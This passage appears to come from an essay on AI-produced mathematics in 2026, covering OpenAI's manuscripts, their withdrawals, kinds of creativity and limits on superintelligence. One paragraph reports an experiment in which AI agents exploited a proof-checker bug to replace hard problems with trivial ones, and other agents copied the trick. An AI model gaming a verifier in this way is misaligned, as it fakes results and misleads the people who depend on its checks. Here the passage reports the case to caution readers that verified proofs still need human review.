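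Errors were found within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. Few people can have read most of the 722 manuscripts closely, so the three withdrawals do not establish an error rate.

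A proof that passes a computer check can still mislead if the formal statement differs from the original question. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Nothing suggests that this happened with OpenAI's manuscripts, but a person still has to check that each formal statement matches the original question.

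A fixed list of problems is better evidence of how often AI succeeds than a collection of successes. As of September 2026, AI had solved two (3%) of the 68 open Erdős problems in Epoch AI's set within a fixed budget, and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts. Both rates are lower than OpenAI's 9%, though the two sets of problems may differ a lot in difficulty.

### New concepts or faster search

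Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity, which help in judging what these results show. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, as AlphaGo did in 2016 with a surprising move against Lee Sedol. *Transformative* creativity produces a new way of thinking, as quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI's achievements are mostly of the first two kinds.

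| Result | Kind of work | What it shows so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | Finding published answers | Search of the literature |
| Unit-distance conjecture, May 2026 | Disproving a conjecture | Exploration, perhaps with new ideas |
| Ten results from Astra | Solving or advancing open problems | Combination and exploration |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Constructing a flow that breaks down | Exploration by a very large group |
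| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Full and partial solutions in many fields | Too early to tell |

The middle rows are judgements from the outside, because the statement of a result doesn't show whether a counterexample came from a long search through known constructions or from an idea nobody had thought of. OpenAI says the unit-distance disproof has already inspired further work, which would suggest a useful new idea, but the company is not a neutral judge of that.

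Later mathematics will provide better evidence, because new concepts usually prove useful beyond the problem that prompted them. Évariste Galois used groups in the 1830s to explain which equations have a solution by formula, and physicists now use them to classify particles. If mathematicians start using definitions from the OpenAI manuscripts to solve their own problems, that will be a good sign that the work is transformative. Poor writing may delay this. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the manuscript so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

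The model may have done more than search. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspect that it posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Choosing good questions is a large part of a mathematician's creative work. Willison (2026) describes Terence Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which people keep the creative parts and machines do most of the technical work. A model that chose its own questions would already be doing some of the creative work that Tao's vision leaves to people.

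None of this yet demonstrates reach in the strict sense, because people can check these proofs and might have found them eventually. Clearer evidence would be a well-written, formally verified proof that specialists couldn't understand after years of trying.

### What speed and copying cannot remove

Some problems would remain hard for any machine. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports a suggestion by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that exponentially growing complexity may be a barrier to machines as well as people. He thinks it could also explain why whales and elephants, which have larger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. The comparison with animals is weak evidence, since a large body needs a large brain to run it, but the point about complexity has a firm basis in mathematics. For many practical problems, such as finding the best possible route or timetable,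 every known exact method takes time that grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

Limits on finding exact solutions often matter less than they seem to. No computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, but programs play superbly without it. Genewein and colleagues point out that a limit on exact solutions is therefore a poor guide to what a superintelligence could achieve in practice. A forecaster would need to know which problems also lack good approximate solutions, and theorists know much less about that than about exact ones.

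OpenAI has made an unconfirmed claim that its model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that certain problems are hard even to approximate. One is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more, unless a whole class of apparently hard problems turns out to be easy. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a program could still do better on most real networks.

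Some supposed limits might turn out not to exist. Genewein and colleagues also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. The hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. If one of the refutations holds up, some problems would be easier than theorists had assumed, for both people and machines.

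Measurement errors limit how far ahead a machine can predict a chaotic system such as the weather, because small errors at the start grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Real forecasts would gain less, because errors at small scales grow faster. A faster computer using the same measurements would produce the forecast sooner but would not predict further ahead. Elections and markets add the complication that people react to predictions about them.

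Missing data is the clearest limit. DeepMind uses AIXI as its theoretical upper bound on intelligence. AIXI is an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives simpler ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit an explanation takes to write down. An explanation 20 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of about a million to one against. If each observation favours the longer explanation by two to one, the agent needs 20 observations before the two are level. If only five such observations exist, extra speed or more copies of the agent cannot supply the other 15. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and no real system can learn from less data than AIXI on average across all computable worlds.
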